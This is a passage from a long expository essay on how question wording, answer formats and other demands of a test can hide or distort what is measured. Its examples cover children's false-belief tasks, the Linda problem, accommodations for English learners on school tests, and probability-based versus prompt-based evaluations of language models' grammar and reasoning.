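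In their meta-analysis, Wellman and colleagues grouped the "look first" question with other questions that specify a time, and found that these helped only older children. Yazdi and colleagues replied that the meta-analysis had stopped collecting studies in January 1998 and so missed several later experiments with three-year-olds. In their own last experiment, they asked the same children both what Sally thought and where she would look first, after checking that the children could answer both questions about a true belief. Among 22 children with an average age of three years and three months, 14% answered the "think" question correctly and 55% the "look first" question. Ten children passed only the "look first" question, and none passed only the "think" question.

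A score of 55% could still come from guessing. Yazdi and colleagues object that children hardly ever guess on the ordinary task, so there is no particular reason to think they start when the question improves. The Iranian data partly support this. About half of the three-year-olds' answers to the "look first" question were correct, which looks like chance. But if all 45 children had been guessing, about 23 would have got exactly one of the two stories right, and only 12 did. The average seems to combine children who understood with others who kept making the usual mistake.

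The two sides also disagree about what equal gains at every age would mean. Wellman and colleagues think that a task change that helps everyone equally doesn't explain the age difference, which they attribute to a real change in how children understand belief. Yazdi and colleagues think that even the youngest children have the concept but are bad at setting aside what they know to be true, and that this ability improves slowly with age. If so, a better question should help at every age, and older children should still do better. Scholl and Leslie (2001), in *Minds, Modules, and Meta-Analysis*, called the meta-analysis methodologically useful but said it made no theoretical progress on the mechanisms behind theory of mind. That seems fair, since both accounts allow for the main pattern in the meta-analysis.

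This dispute also makes it less certain that "look first" works by correcting a misreading. The phrase may instead draw attention to the first location, which would help even a child who already understood the question. Yazdi and colleagues cite a related finding that many four-year-olds who pass the ordinary task fail if Sally wants to avoid the object instead of finding it. Children do not reliably solve this version until about six. The question is the same in both versions, so misreading its words would not explain why only one is hard.

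A test with no question might avoid the problem. Baratgin and colleagues mention studies in which children's gaze or actions suggest that they track false beliefs from about 15 months. But Kulke and colleagues (2018) tried to repeat several experiments that relied on where people look, and mostly failed. Wellman and colleagues cite a wholly nonverbal task by Call and Tomasello in which children improved at about the same ages as in the usual task.

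### Adults and the bank teller

Adults also misunderstand experimenters' questions. In *The influence of intention, outcome and question-wording*, Nobes, Panagiotaki and Bartholomew (2016) repeated earlier studies in which people judged actions with good or bad intentions and good or bad results. When asked the original question, whether the act was acceptable, children and adults again judged mainly by the result. When they rephrased the question, children aged five to six and older judged mainly by the intention. Nobes and colleagues conclude that the earlier method had often substantially underestimated both children and adults.

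The longest dispute about adults concerns a problem that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1983. They described Linda, a bright and outspoken woman of 31 who had studied philosophy and cared about social justice as a student. They then asked which was more probable, that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. About 85% of 142 people chose the second. This breaks a basic rule of probability, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller:

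P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

Tversky and Kahneman called the mistake the conjunction fallacy. They had already considered one misreading, in which people take "Linda is a bank teller" to imply that she is not a feminist. When they changed the option to say that she is a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement, 57% of people still made the error. The misreading therefore seems to explain some of the wrong answers but not most.

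Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999) suspected that participants took "probable" to mean plausible or believable, as it can in everyday English. It is more believable that someone like Linda is a feminist bank teller than that she is just a bank teller. They also argued that people normally expect what they are told to be relevant, and the mathematical reading makes the description of Linda irrelevant, because she can't be more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, whatever she is like. When they asked participants to paraphrase the question, only a minority gave "probable" a mathematical meaning. When they asked how many of 200 women like Linda were bank tellers and how many were feminist bank tellers, far fewer people gave a higher number for feminist bank tellers.

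Asking for numbers of women removes the ambiguous word, but it may also make the problem easier by leading people to picture one group inside another. So the improvement does not prove that people had misread the original question. The improvement is also not dependable. Hertwig and Kahneman later each stated what they expected to find, then ran experiments together with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. They reported in 2001 that asking for numbers did not by itself eliminate the error.

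Tentori, Bonini and Osherson (2004) tried to rule out the misreadings. They asked people which was most probable for a randomly chosen Scandinavian: blond hair, blond hair and blue eyes, or blond hair without blue eyes. Because the third option was listed, people had little reason to read plain "blond hair" as excluding blue eyes. Many still chose blond hair and blue eyes.

The word "probable" remained, but the same three researchers removed it in another study that year. "A different conjunction fallacy" asked people to bet money on statements, and its design again discouraged them from reading the single statement as meaning that the other was false. Participants still often bet more on two statements both being true than on one of them, although any outcome that won the first bet would also have won the second at the same stakes.

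## Language difficulty in school tests and how it is corrected for

Psychologists who suspect a misunderstanding can reword a question for a few dozen children and see whether the answers change. Schools have the same problem on a much larger scale. In *On the Effectiveness of Pop-Up English Language Glossary Accommodations for EL Students* (2017), Cohen, Tracy and Cohen report that US schools have 4.4 million English learners, pupils who are still learning the language of their tests. Federal law requires states to include these pupils in state-wide tests and to offer them appropriate help. Researchers have therefore tested many kinds of help and developed a way to distinguish help with the language from help with the answers.

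### Measuring too much or too little

Samuel Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), described two ways a test can fail to match its construct, the quality it is meant to measure. Construct-irrelevant variance arises when scores also depend on some other trait or on the method of testing, such as how willing pupils are to guess. Construct underrepresentation arises when the test leaves out important parts of the construct. A mathematics test in difficult English has construct-irrelevant variance, because marks depend partly on how well pupils read. Removing the language and setting only bare sums avoids that problem but underrepresents mathematics if the construct includes solving practical problems.

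Messick also distinguished irrelevant difficulty from irrelevant easiness. Heavy reading demands in a test of subject knowledge make the scores of poor readers and English learners too low. A passage in a reading test can make scores too high for pupils who already know it well. Simplifying a question can remove irrelevant difficulty but also add irrelevant easiness, for instance by giving away the method.

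American testers work under the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which three professional associations publish jointly. According to the 2014 edition, quoted by Tindal (2025) in *Rethinking "Standardization" for NAEP to Increase Equity and Access*, changing the standard procedure for some people can make their scores more comparable with everyone else's. Such a change is called an accommodation if scores stay comparable, and a modification if the changed test measures only part of the construct. Researchers call rewriting questions in simpler language "linguistic modification", although they intend it as an accommodation in this sense.

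### A word problem in plain English

Here is an invented problem whose wording is harder than its mathematics:

> A consignment of 96 notebooks, which a local merchant had purchased for the purpose of resale, was distributed equally among 8 containers. If the contents of 3 of the containers were subsequently sold, how many notebooks remained?

A linguistically simplified version might read:

> A shop has 96 notebooks. It puts the same number in each of 8 boxes. It sells 3 full boxes. How many notebooks does the shop have left?

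The answer to both is 60. The second version replaces "consignment", "merchant" and "subsequently" with common words or drops them. It turns passive verbs into active ones and the "if" clause into a plain statement. It also cuts the clause about resale, which doesn't affect the answer, and its longest sentence has 10 words instead of 22. Cohen and colleagues list most of the features changed here, including long sentences, rare words, conditional phrases and the passive voice, among those earlier research linked to a test's linguistic complexity.

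The new version requires the same mathematics. Pupils still have to see that putting the same number in each box calls for division, and that selling three boxes leaves five. The numbers also appear in the same order, so their order doesn't make the steps any easier to find.

Jamal Abedi and Carol Lord tested this kind of rewriting in "The language factor in mathematics tests" (2001). They took published questions from the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), the main national survey of what American pupils know, and wrote a simpler version of each. They gave 1,174 eighth-grade pupils, aged about 13 or 14, tests that contained both original and simplified questions. Scores were slightly higher on the simplified questions. English learners gained more than fluent speakers. Pupils from poorer families and those in low-level and average mathematics classes also gained more than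 their peers.

Tindal describes a 1997 report by Abedi and colleagues that also compared original and simplified questions. It found no statistically significant difference overall, though pupils in low and average mathematics classes did slightly better on the simplified questions. They may have benefited because they were also weaker readers. Or plain wording may leave more attention free for the mathematics, which would help anyone who finds the mathematics hard, however well they read.

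### What makes a change fair

If pupils score higher after a test is changed, the change may have removed an obstacle or simply made the test easier. To find out which, testers can also give the changed test to pupils who never had the obstacle. Under the interaction hypothesis, a fair change, or accommodation, raises the scores of pupils who need it and leaves other pupils' scores about the same. Fuchs and Fuchs proposed a looser requirement in 1999, the differential boost, under which both groups may gain as long as those who need the change gain more.

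Suppose a tester tries two changes to a mathematics test. The first rewords the questions in plain language, and the second keeps the original wording but adds a hint about which calculation to do. The average scores, in percent, are as follows.

| | Original test | Plain wording | Original wording with hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| English learners | 48 | 58 | 60 |
| Fluent speakers | 70 | 71 | 82 |
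| Gap between the groups | 22 | 13 | 22 |

A tester who looked only at the English learners would choose the hints, which raise their score by 12 points instead of 10. But the hints raise the fluent speakers' score by 12 points too. The differential boost is the first group's gain minus the second group's:

- Plain wording: (58 − 48) − (71 − 70) = 9
- Hints: (60 − 48) − (82 − 70) = 0

The plain wording helps almost only the pupils with a language obstacle, whereas the hints make the test easier for everyone.

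In a study by Abedi and colleagues that Tindal describes, extra time raised scores by one point across the whole sample and a glossary with extra time raised them by two, but only simplified wording narrowed the gap between English learners and others. *Accommodations for English Language Learner Students* (Sato, Rabinowitz and colleagues, 2010) compared original and simplified mathematics questions in three groups of pupils. Pupils received one version or the other at random, according to Education Week's *Testing Accommodations for ELLs* (2010). English learners gained most from the simplified wording. Fluent speakers who had not reached the proficient level in English language arts (reading and writing) gained less, and those who had reached it gained virtually nothing. This order was the same under all four scoring methods, although the results otherwise varied with the method.

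The middle group, weak readers whose first language is English, makes this study more persuasive than a comparison of two groups would be. If the original wording was an obstacle, these students should have gained something from the change, and they did. But they may also have been weaker at mathematics, so the result does not entirely rule out that the new wording made the mathematics easier.

An accommodation can be fair even if it also helps pupils who don't need it. In a 2005 review of 28 studies, Sireci and colleagues pointed out that when other pupils gain too, the standard conditions may be too strict for everyone. This is probably true of time limits. In a 2012 meta-analysis by Gregg and Nelson, extra time raised the scores of students with learning disabilities by 0.90 standard deviations and those of other students by 0.66. (An average student who gains one standard deviation overtakes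 about a third of the others.) If a test isn't meant to measure speed, it makes sense to relax the time limit for everyone. Likewise, if plain wording also helps fluent speakers on a test that isn't meant to measure language skill, it makes sense to use that wording for everyone.

A change to a test can produce a differential boost and still be unfair. On a multiplication test, a calculator would help pupils who cannot multiply more than those who can, but it would also do the multiplication the test was meant to measure. English learners often know less of the subject as well as less English, so help with the subject could give them the larger gain. The same problem arises when testers compare AI systems before and after a change to the prompt. On an easy test, fluent speakers who already score 95% have almost no room to improve, so nearly any change will seem to help English learners more.

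### How much the usual changes help

Four meta-analyses have combined the experiments on accommodations for English learners. Kieffer and colleagues published the first in 2009, followed by Pennock-Roman and Rivera in 2011 and Li and Suen in 2012 (*The Effects of Test Accommodations for English Language Learners*). The most recent, *Are Accommodations for English Learners on State Accountability Assessments Evidence-Based?* (Rios, Ihlenfeldt and Chavez, 2020), also summarises the other three. The table gives gains in standard deviations.

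| Meta-analysis | Studies | Results combined | Gain for English learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kieffer and colleagues | 11 | 38 | 0.04 on average; 0.18 with English dictionaries or glossaries |
| Pennock-Roman and Rivera | 14 | 50 | 0.29 with pop-up English glossaries under tight time limits; 0.23 with English dictionaries or glossaries and plenty of time |
| Li and Suen | 19 | 85 | 0.16 on average; 0.57 for pupils with little English |
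| Rios and colleagues | 26 | 95 | 0.16 on average; no single type of help reliably above zero |

A gain of 0.16 standard deviations would take a pupil from the middle of the English learners to about their 56th percentile. This modest gain leaves most of the gap between English learners and other pupils. Eldridge (2014), in *Accommodations for English Language Learners*, reports that in Kieffer and colleagues' analysis, English dictionaries and glossaries closed 20% of the gap in mathematics and 24% in science, and were the only accommodations found to work reliably. The accommodations the researchers studied did not affect other pupils' scores, and so appeared to be fair.

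Whether a kind of help works seems to depend on the pupil and the conditions. Looking words up on paper takes time, and Pennock-Roman and Rivera found that pupils with a paper bilingual glossary and no extra time did worse than pupils with no help. They also found that Spanish versions helped pupils with little English, while plain English helped those at an intermediate level. Translation can make a test harder for pupils who learned the subject in English, because a child taught fractions in English may never have come across the Spanish word for "denominator".

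Researchers disagree about how strong the evidence is that such help works. A review brief from the National Center on Educational Outcomes (NCEO) rates the evidence as strongest for simplified English and, for pupils who read Spanish well enough, Spanish translations. Rios and colleagues found that no type of help they tested, including simplified English and translation, had an average effect statistically different from zero. Both assessments could be right about the direction of the effects, because when studies are small, failing to find a reliable benefit is weak evidence that there is none.

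Many of these studies were very small. Just over half of the results that Rios and colleagues used to compare types of help came from samples of fewer than 100 pupils. With 50 pupils in each of two groups, the 95% margin of error on their difference is about 0.39 standard deviations, more than twice the average gain. Researchers who want an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 0.16 need about 600 pupils in each group. Fairness is even harder to establish because it requires four groups. With 50 pupils in each, the margin of error on a differential boost is about 0.55 standard deviations.

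Rios and colleagues estimate that about 91% of the variation in results between studies reflects real differences, for example in the pupils, the tests or the quality of the help, rather than chance. The average of 0.16 may therefore combine accommodations that worked well with others that did nothing or did harm. Their analysis covers only English learners, so it cannot show whether a gain was fair.

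One study that avoided many of these weaknesses is the trial by Cohen and colleagues, who added pop-up English glossaries to some questions in a state-wide computer test of mathematics and English language arts. Pupils in grades 3 and 7, aged about 8 and 12, could click on a marked word to see or hear a short explanation. The computer decided at random which pupils got the glossaries. The test had no time limit, and the questions did not count towards pupils' marks. The researchers analysed the answers with a model that can be written as

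P(correct) = Φ(d + a·E + b·G + c·E·G + u)

The the term d stands for how easy the question is, and u for the pupil's general proficiency. E is 1 for an English learner and 0 for anyone else, G is 1 if the question has a glossary and 0 if not, and Φ turns the total into a probability. The number b is the glossary's effect on fluent speakers, and c is its additional effect on English learners. Under the interaction hypothesis, b is zero and c is positive for an ideal accommodation.

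The glossaries raised English learners' scores and left other pupils' scores unchanged on only one of the four tests, grade 7 language arts. In grade 3, scores were slightly lower with glossaries in both subjects, and in mathematics the glossaries seemed to lower English learners' scores in both grades. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the extra material took up attention the pupils needed for the problem. In mathematics it may also have drawn them to words that didn't matter. For example, a pupil who doesn't know the word "strawberries" can still add the numbers in a question about how many strawberries two friends have between them.

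Rios and colleagues left this trial out because its report did not give the figures needed to calculate an effect size. Their meta-analysis, the newest, therefore lacks a large randomised study with mostly disappointing results. Tindal's review includes the trial and also concludes that the evidence on help for English learners is mixed.

State testing programmes have not followed the evidence closely. When Rios and colleagues examined the 2017–18 rules of 29 programmes, only Kentucky's offered simplified English in mathematics, although researchers had studied it more than almost any other accommodation. Most programmes allowed commercial bilingual dictionaries that only match words between two languages, but Kieffer and colleagues had found no reliable benefit from bilingual dictionaries. Only five programmes recommended which accommodations to give to pupils at different levels of English.

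Good help can still produce small gains. Kieffer and colleagues suggest that pupils learn a subject largely through language, so those who struggled to follow lessons in English may never have learned the mathematics. In that case, rewording the questions could not make up for what they don't know, and much of the gap would reflect a real difference in knowledge. This is a possible explanation that the researchers have not confirmed. To test it, they would need another measure of what the pupils know, such as an interview in the language they know best.

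### When reading is part of the mathematics

The test for fairness works only if somebody has already decided what the construct includes. Messick called this "a tricky and contentious issue" and gave an example from mathematics. A tester who wants to measure mathematical knowledge might reasonably treat skill in communicating mathematical ideas as irrelevant. But in 1989 the US National Council of Teachers of Mathematics set standards for a broader ability, "mathematical power", that includes both. A test of mathematical power is therefore supposed to have some language difficulty.

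A third version of the notebook problem could read "Divide 96 by 8, then multiply the result by 5." It has even less language than the simplified version and would be a good question for a test of arithmetic, but on a test of problem solving it would tell pupils which calculations to do, which is most of what they are supposed to work out. Knowing rare words like "consignment" is probably irrelevant to what either test measures. Phrases such as "equally among" and "at least" are harder to classify, because pupils learn to read them correctly as part of their mathematics lessons.

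This makes glossaries for mathematics tests awkward to write. Explaining "perimeter" may give away what the question was testing, so Cohen and colleagues explained only words the test was not meant to measure. They found that well-written mathematics questions contain few such words whose meaning matters to the answer. Ordinary dictionaries define both kinds of word, so *Accommodations for English Language Learners and Students with Disabilities* (Abedi and Ewers, 2013) advises against using them.

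Reading tests are even harder to correct for language difficulty, because language is what they measure. A 2014 meta-analysis by Buzick and Stone found that reading a test aloud raised the scores of pupils with disabilities by 0.56 standard deviations in reading but only 0.13 in mathematics. In reading, they gained more than other pupils did, and this differential boost meets the looser test for fairness. Reading aloud is a fair accommodation if the test measures understanding of a text, but if it measures whether pupils can turn print into words, the person reading aloud does the task for them, and the boost shows only which pupils needed that help.

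A similar doubt applies to one of Rios and colleagues' findings. They estimate that accommodations raised scores by about 0.40 standard deviations less in mathematics and science than in other subjects, mainly reading and history, though the estimate is imprecise. They had expected a smaller effect in these subjects, reasoning that pupils who do not know the material gain little from understanding the question. But reading scores may also rise more because language help supplies part of what a reading test measures.

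Even a reading test can contain language that is irrelevant to the skill it measures. Cohen and colleagues argue that English learners may stumble over idioms that other pupils grew up with. More than 30% of the words and phrases in the glossaries for their language arts questions were figurative, compared with fewer than 10% in mathematics, and they think this may be why the glossaries helped older pupils in language arts. Whoever defines what the test measures has to decide whether knowing an idiom counts as reading skill.

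Whether to reduce a test's reading demands also depends on how people will use the score. Messick notes that if testers only want to predict performance in a setting that demands both reading and subject knowledge, the reading demands belong in the test. A university that teaches physics in English might predict its students' marks better from a test with harder wording. But a low score on that test would not show that an applicant knows little physics.

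## Extra demands that a test adds to the skill it tests

Auxiliary task demands are things a test requires for success that are not part of the skill it is meant to measure. A mathematics question, for example, also requires pupils to read, even if a school puts it into plainer English. People who test language models can sometimes skip the question and look at the numbers the model computes, which helps them estimate how much of a low score comes from these demands.

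The demands a test adds are different from the difficulty of the skill it tests. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, explain the distinction with arithmetic. Larger numbers make the arithmetic itself harder. Putting the same sum into a story about apples leaves the arithmetic unchanged but adds reading, although a story about something familiar may make the sum easier. A test with few added demands can therefore still be very hard.

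### One sentence tested in three ways

A language model gives a probability to every possible next word (strictly, to every token, which may be part of a word). Multiplying these gives the probability of a whole sentence:

P(every child has studied) = P(every) × P(child | every) × P(has | every child) × P(studied | every child has)

In *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, Hu and Levy (2023) tested whether models know, for example, that "Every child has studied" is grammatical and "Every child have studied" is not. Linguists call two sentences like these, which differ in a single grammatical feature, a minimal pair.

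The most demanding way to test this knowledge is to show the model one of the sentences and ask whether it is a good sentence of English, yes or no. A correct answer requires knowing that "every child" takes "has". It also requires understanding what people mean by a good sentence, judging the sentence instead of continuing it, and expressing that judgment with the right word.

A less demanding way is to show the model both sentences, numbered 1 and 2, and ask which is better. The model no longer has to decide how good a sentence must be to get a "yes", but it has to match the sentence it prefers to its number.

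The least demanding way to test a model's grammar is to compute the probability it gives to a grammatical sentence and an ungrammatical one, without asking it a question. The model passes if the grammatical sentence is more probable. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, imagine a model that never saw the word "grammatical" in training. It could know as much grammar as any other model and still be unable to answer a question about it.

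Hu and Levy ran all three versions on 735 minimal pairs, with three wordings for each question. They tested six models, three from Google's Flan-T5 family and three from OpenAI's GPT-3 family. They scored the questions by comparing the probabilities of the permitted answers, such as "Yes" and "No", so no model lost marks for a rambling reply. Comparing the sentences' probabilities still gave the best results on the English grammar tests. Models that did better than chance on the questions did better when choosing between two sentences than when judging one.

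Another of their experiments isolates the demand almost completely. They gave models the start of a sentence, such as "A butterfly is a flying insect with four large", and measured the probability of the right next word, "wings". Then they asked the models which word was most likely to come next. A model that handled the question perfectly would give "wings" the same probability both times, because it already predicts the next word without being asked. The probabilities differed, and the right word's probability was usually lower when the researchers asked the question.

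### Smaller models lose more

Developmental psychologists have found that extra demands hide more of younger children's abilities than of older children's. Hu and Frank expected extra demands to hide more of what less capable models can do, too. They tested 13 models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, whose count is a common measure of a model's size. For grammar and word prediction, they compared asking the model questions with reading the probabilities it assigned. For two kinds of reasoning, they compared letting the model write an answer with checking which of several given answers it assigned the highest probability.

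Models generally scored higher on the less demanding version, and the gap was smaller for larger models. This trend was statistically significant for word prediction, reasoning by analogy and, only just, grammar (p = 0.046), but not for problems with a tempting wrong answer. The Pythia family of models showed no clear trend in reasoning or grammar. Hu and Frank also tested one model at ten points during its training, and the less demanding tests revealed its abilities earlier.

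*Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (Chen and Jumelet, 2026) later measured the gap more clearly, using about 121,000 minimal pairs that test subject-verb agreement in 101 languages. In the seven languages with the most text on the web, the smallest base model in Google's Gemma 3 family (1 billion parameters) scored 47 percentage points lower when asked than when the researchers compared probabilities. For the largest (27 billion), the gap was 7 points. These base models had only learned to continue text. In the versions post-trained to follow instructions, the gaps were 23 and 4 points.

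The table gives the average accuracy, in percent, of the largest post-trained model they tested from each of six families, across all 101 languages.

| Model (billions of parameters) | Comparing probabilities | Asking which sentence is correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (8) | 79 | 57 | 22 |
| TinyAya (3.35) | 75 | 55 | 20 |
| Qwen 3 (30) | 78 | 69 | 9 |
| Gemma 3 (27) | 79 | 74 | 5 |
| Qwen 3.5 (35) | 82 | 80 | 2 |
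| Gemma 4 (31) | 76 | 82 | −6 |

A tester who only asked would conclude that Gemma 4 knows far more grammar than Llama 3. The probabilities put Llama 3 slightly ahead.

Gemma 4's gap became negative because its probability score fell during post-training. Before post-training, the model scored 86% on probabilities and 84% when asked. Post-training lowered the first score by ten points and the second by only two. Chen and Jumelet interpret the fall in the probability score as damage to the model's grammar. It may partly come from the measurement, because they placed the sentences in a chat format for post-trained models, and a bare sentence with no request is unusual in a chat.

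Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, compared two ways of testing 21 open models. Models with fewer than 70 billion parameters did better when measured by the probabilities they assigned, while larger ones did better when asked. Being asked about simple grammar therefore no longer seems to be much of an obstacle for large recent models. But *Explain-then-Process* (2025) describes models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that still had trouble. They began a grammar judgement by paraphrasing the two sentences and often lost the feature they had to judge.

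### Why a skill can seem to appear suddenly

In 2022, Wei and colleagues described "emergent" abilities, which smaller models seem to lack and larger ones have. Hu and Frank point out that the model size at which an ability appears depends on the test as well as the ability.

Suppose that each of four models is ten times the size of the one before, and that they know the grammar behind 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of a set of minimal pairs. On the other pairs they guess. When the tester asks in words, a model must also manage four extra things: understand the question, keep both sentences in view, compare them, and match its choice to a number. Let q be its chance of managing each one, and suppose it guesses if any of them goes wrong. If k is the share of pairs it knows, its accuracy is

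½ + ½ × k when the tester compares probabilities

½ + ½ × k × q⁴ when the tester asks

| Model | k | q | Comparing probabilities | Asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 0.6 | 0.30 | 80% | 50% |
| Second | 0.7 | 0.50 | 85% | 52% |
| Third | 0.8 | 0.80 | 90% | 66% |
| Largest | 0.9 | 0.95 | 95% | 87% |

The models' knowledge of grammar grew by the same amount at each step, but someone who only asked them would report that the two smaller models know no grammar and that the knowledge emerges in the third. The ability to handle each demand didn't jump either, but a model must handle all four at once. If its chance of handling each one is middling, its chance of handling all four is the fourth power of that, which is close to zero.

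A sudden improvement can also reflect a real jump in the skill. If the skill requires getting several steps right, as a long calculation does, its success rate can rise just as steeply. To tell whether a jump comes from the skill or from the test's extra demands, testers need a second test of the same skill with fewer of those demands.

### Training for people, none for models

Comparing probabilities avoids asking the model a question, but the model can still lack context that people had. This happened with nested sentences such as "The keys that the man near the shelves holds are rusty" (an invented example), in which "holds" has to agree with "man" and "are" with "keys". As described earlier, people had received training on such sentences that the models lacked, and the models caught up with them once Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt.

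The examples might have taught the models something about nested agreement, but a handful of sentences is very little to learn a grammatical rule from. It seems more likely that the examples showed the models what kind of text to expect. The same question applies to the training people received. A fair comparison gives this help to both the models and the people, or to neither.

A few words of context can raise a model's score. Chen and Jumelet put a short sentence, such as the German for "This is a sentence in German", in front of each test sentence and compared probabilities as before. Average accuracy rose by about two points, with the largest gains in languages that have little text on the web. Hu and Levy had found a similar effect in a small trial in Chinese, where GPT-3.5 scored about 60% on bare sentences and 80% when asked which sentence was better. They suggest that a model trained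 mostly on English may have benefited from seeing more Chinese first.

### Whether models judge grammar as people do

The choice of test decided the outcome of a dispute that began in 2023. In *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023) asked three OpenAI models whether each of 80 sentences was grammatically correct, ten times per sentence. Only 57% of the answers were right. The models answered "yes" 75% of the time and often changed their answer when a sentence was repeated. Eighty native speakers were much better at spotting the ungrammatical sentences, and more consistent. Dentella and colleagues concluded that the models were insensitive to the errors and had not learned the rules.

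They considered whether the models had not understood the task, and gave two reasons to reject that explanation. The first is that the systems show a warning when they cannot complete a request, and none appeared. This reason is weak, because a model can misread a question and answer it without any sign of trouble. The second, more serious reason is a form of the objection, discussed earlier, that no failure could count against the models if critics can always blame the test.

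Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, replied with a test that the models could have failed. They paired each sentence with one that differed only in the grammatical feature being tested, and compared the probabilities the models assigned to the two. Two of the original models, davinci2 and davinci3, scored at or near the maximum on every construction except deeply nested sentences, on which people also did slightly worse than chance (47%). The less probable a sentence was relative to its partner, the fewer people had accepted it.

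They also noticed that people had answered by pressing one of two keys, while the models had answered freely. When they gave the models the same instructions as the people, the bias towards "yes" disappeared in all but davinci2. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 did better than the people. The two davinci models stayed near chance despite their excellent results when measured by probabilities, as one would expect if their main problem was answering the question.

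Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024), in *Reply to Hu et al*, objected that the new test was a different task, because people can judge a sentence alone, whereas the models had only ranked two sentences against each other. They argued that if probability reflected grammar, some cut-off should separate good sentences from bad ones, but the best cut-off they could find classified only 58% to 60% of sentences correctly. They also said the marking was too lenient and quoted one reply, "I will be meeting with John and Karen C", that Hu and colleagues had counted as correct. This criticism is fair but limited, because they don't say how many such replies there were.

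In their 2025 paper, Hu and colleagues explain why a cut-off should fail even for a model with perfect grammar. They write the probability of a sentence s as

P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) × P(g | m) × P(m)

where m is the message somebody might want to express, g records whether they express it grammatically, and the sum runs over all the possibilities. A sentence can be improbable because it is ungrammatical or because few people would want to say it. GPT-2, an early model, finds "The moons emerge" less probable than the ungrammatical "The moon emerge", presumably because people on Earth seldom write about several moons. In a minimal pair the message is nearly the same, so the difference in probability mostly reflects grammar. Their tests on 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese supported this account.

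So the lack of a cut-off is not evidence that a model doesn't know grammar. It does leave open whether a model could judge a sentence in isolation, as people do. GPT-4 managed this when asked, and *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) reports signs that models may internally represent grammaticality separately from probability.

### Knowledge that a model cannot use

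Tests with few demands may instead overstate a model's ability by measuring knowledge it cannot use. A model that gives the right sentence a higher probability but answers questions about it at random is useless to someone who wants a text proofread. The linguist Roni Katzir argues that a model's behaviour directly reflects its competence because a model, unlike a person, does not recover from its mistakes when given more time.

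In tests of grammar, the probabilities that testers compare are the ones the model uses to write. A model that assigns "has" a much higher probability than "have" after "every child" will nearly always write "has", so it does use its grammatical ability in writing, though not in proofreading.

The reply works less well for reasoning. One of Hu and Frank's problems says that a chair and a coat cost $13 together and that the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, but the tempting answer is $3. The smaller models gave correct answers slightly higher probability than tempting ones, so they tended to pass when these were the only two options. But they gave far higher probability to other, stranger answers. A model that gives $1.50 a probability of 2% and $3 a probability of 1% would pass this test but write the right answer only about one time in fifty, so passing is weak evidence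 that it can reason.

Song and colleagues also question whether the two kinds of test measure the same knowledge. Their models did well on both, but the two sets of answers agreed only weakly (a Cohen's kappa of about 0.25, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). A model's answers also predicted its own probabilities no better than they predicted those of a very similar model. Song and colleagues conclude that models use real knowledge about grammar to answer questions, but that this knowledge is distinct from the knowledge they use to write.

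If that is right, a wrong answer to a grammar question is poor evidence about how a model writes, and good probabilities are poor evidence that it can proofread. But testers cannot always choose between the two measures, because when a company withholds a model's probabilities, outside testers can only ask the model questions. Two days before a conference accepted Hu and Levy's paper, OpenAI stopped giving users the probabilities they would have needed to repeat the comparison on one of its newer models.

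## Wording, answer format and scoring rules

Anyone testing a model must decide how to word and lay out the prompt, what form the answer should take, and how the scorer will find the answer and compare it with the key. A poor choice in any of these can cause a correct answer to be marked wrong.

Wording can cause a correct answer to be marked wrong when two versions of a question differ more than the tester thinks. Suppose a tester rephrases "How many orders came in March?" as "What were the March orders?" but keeps 14 as the expected answer. A model that correctly lists all fourteen orders would then be marked wrong because its answer doesn't match the key.

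A model can also lose points because of the required answer format. Many tests ask for JSON, a notation for data with named fields, in which this answer would be {"orders": 14}. If the model counts correctly but omits the closing bracket, the scoring program cannot read its reply.

The scorer can also miss a clearly stated answer. Kurt's *Say What You Mean* gives real examples from a test in which a model had to join the last letters of four names and end its reply with "The final answer is" followed by the result. One reply ended "The final answer is: YOOI". The search pattern allowed only a space after "is", so the colon made it miss the answer.

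In these examples the model had the right answer, but a question's wording and required answer format can also change what the model answers. If it must give a total before counting anything, it will probably make more mistakes, and even a perfect scorer will mark those answers wrong.

### Colons, capitals and unfamiliar instructions

The best-known evidence on layout comes from Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*. They took 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks and changed only the punctuation, spacing, capitals and list numbering of the prompts. For each task they measured the spread, the accuracy with the best layout minus the accuracy with the worst:

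spread = max acc(p) − min acc(p), over all layouts p

The experiments covered three sizes of LLaMA-2, two versions of Falcon-7B, and GPT-3.5. With ten random layouts per task, the median spread was 7.5 percentage points. The headline figure is a spread of 76 points for LLaMA-2-13B, but a wider search over 320 layouts found a spread of 87.6 points for LLaMA-2-70B. In that search, GPT-3.5 had a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56.2.

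In one task, a model had to sort passages into four types of stereotype. Removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" in the prompt raised its accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%. Random guessing would score about 25%, so the colons must have pushed the model towards wrong labels rather than taken away its ability to tell the types apart.

Layout also affected comparisons between models. When LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B beat the other by at least two points with one layout, there was a 14% chance that the other model would win by at least two points with a different layout. In 76% of these reversals, both results were statistically significant, so a tester who used only one layout could have found significant evidence for either model, depending on the layout.

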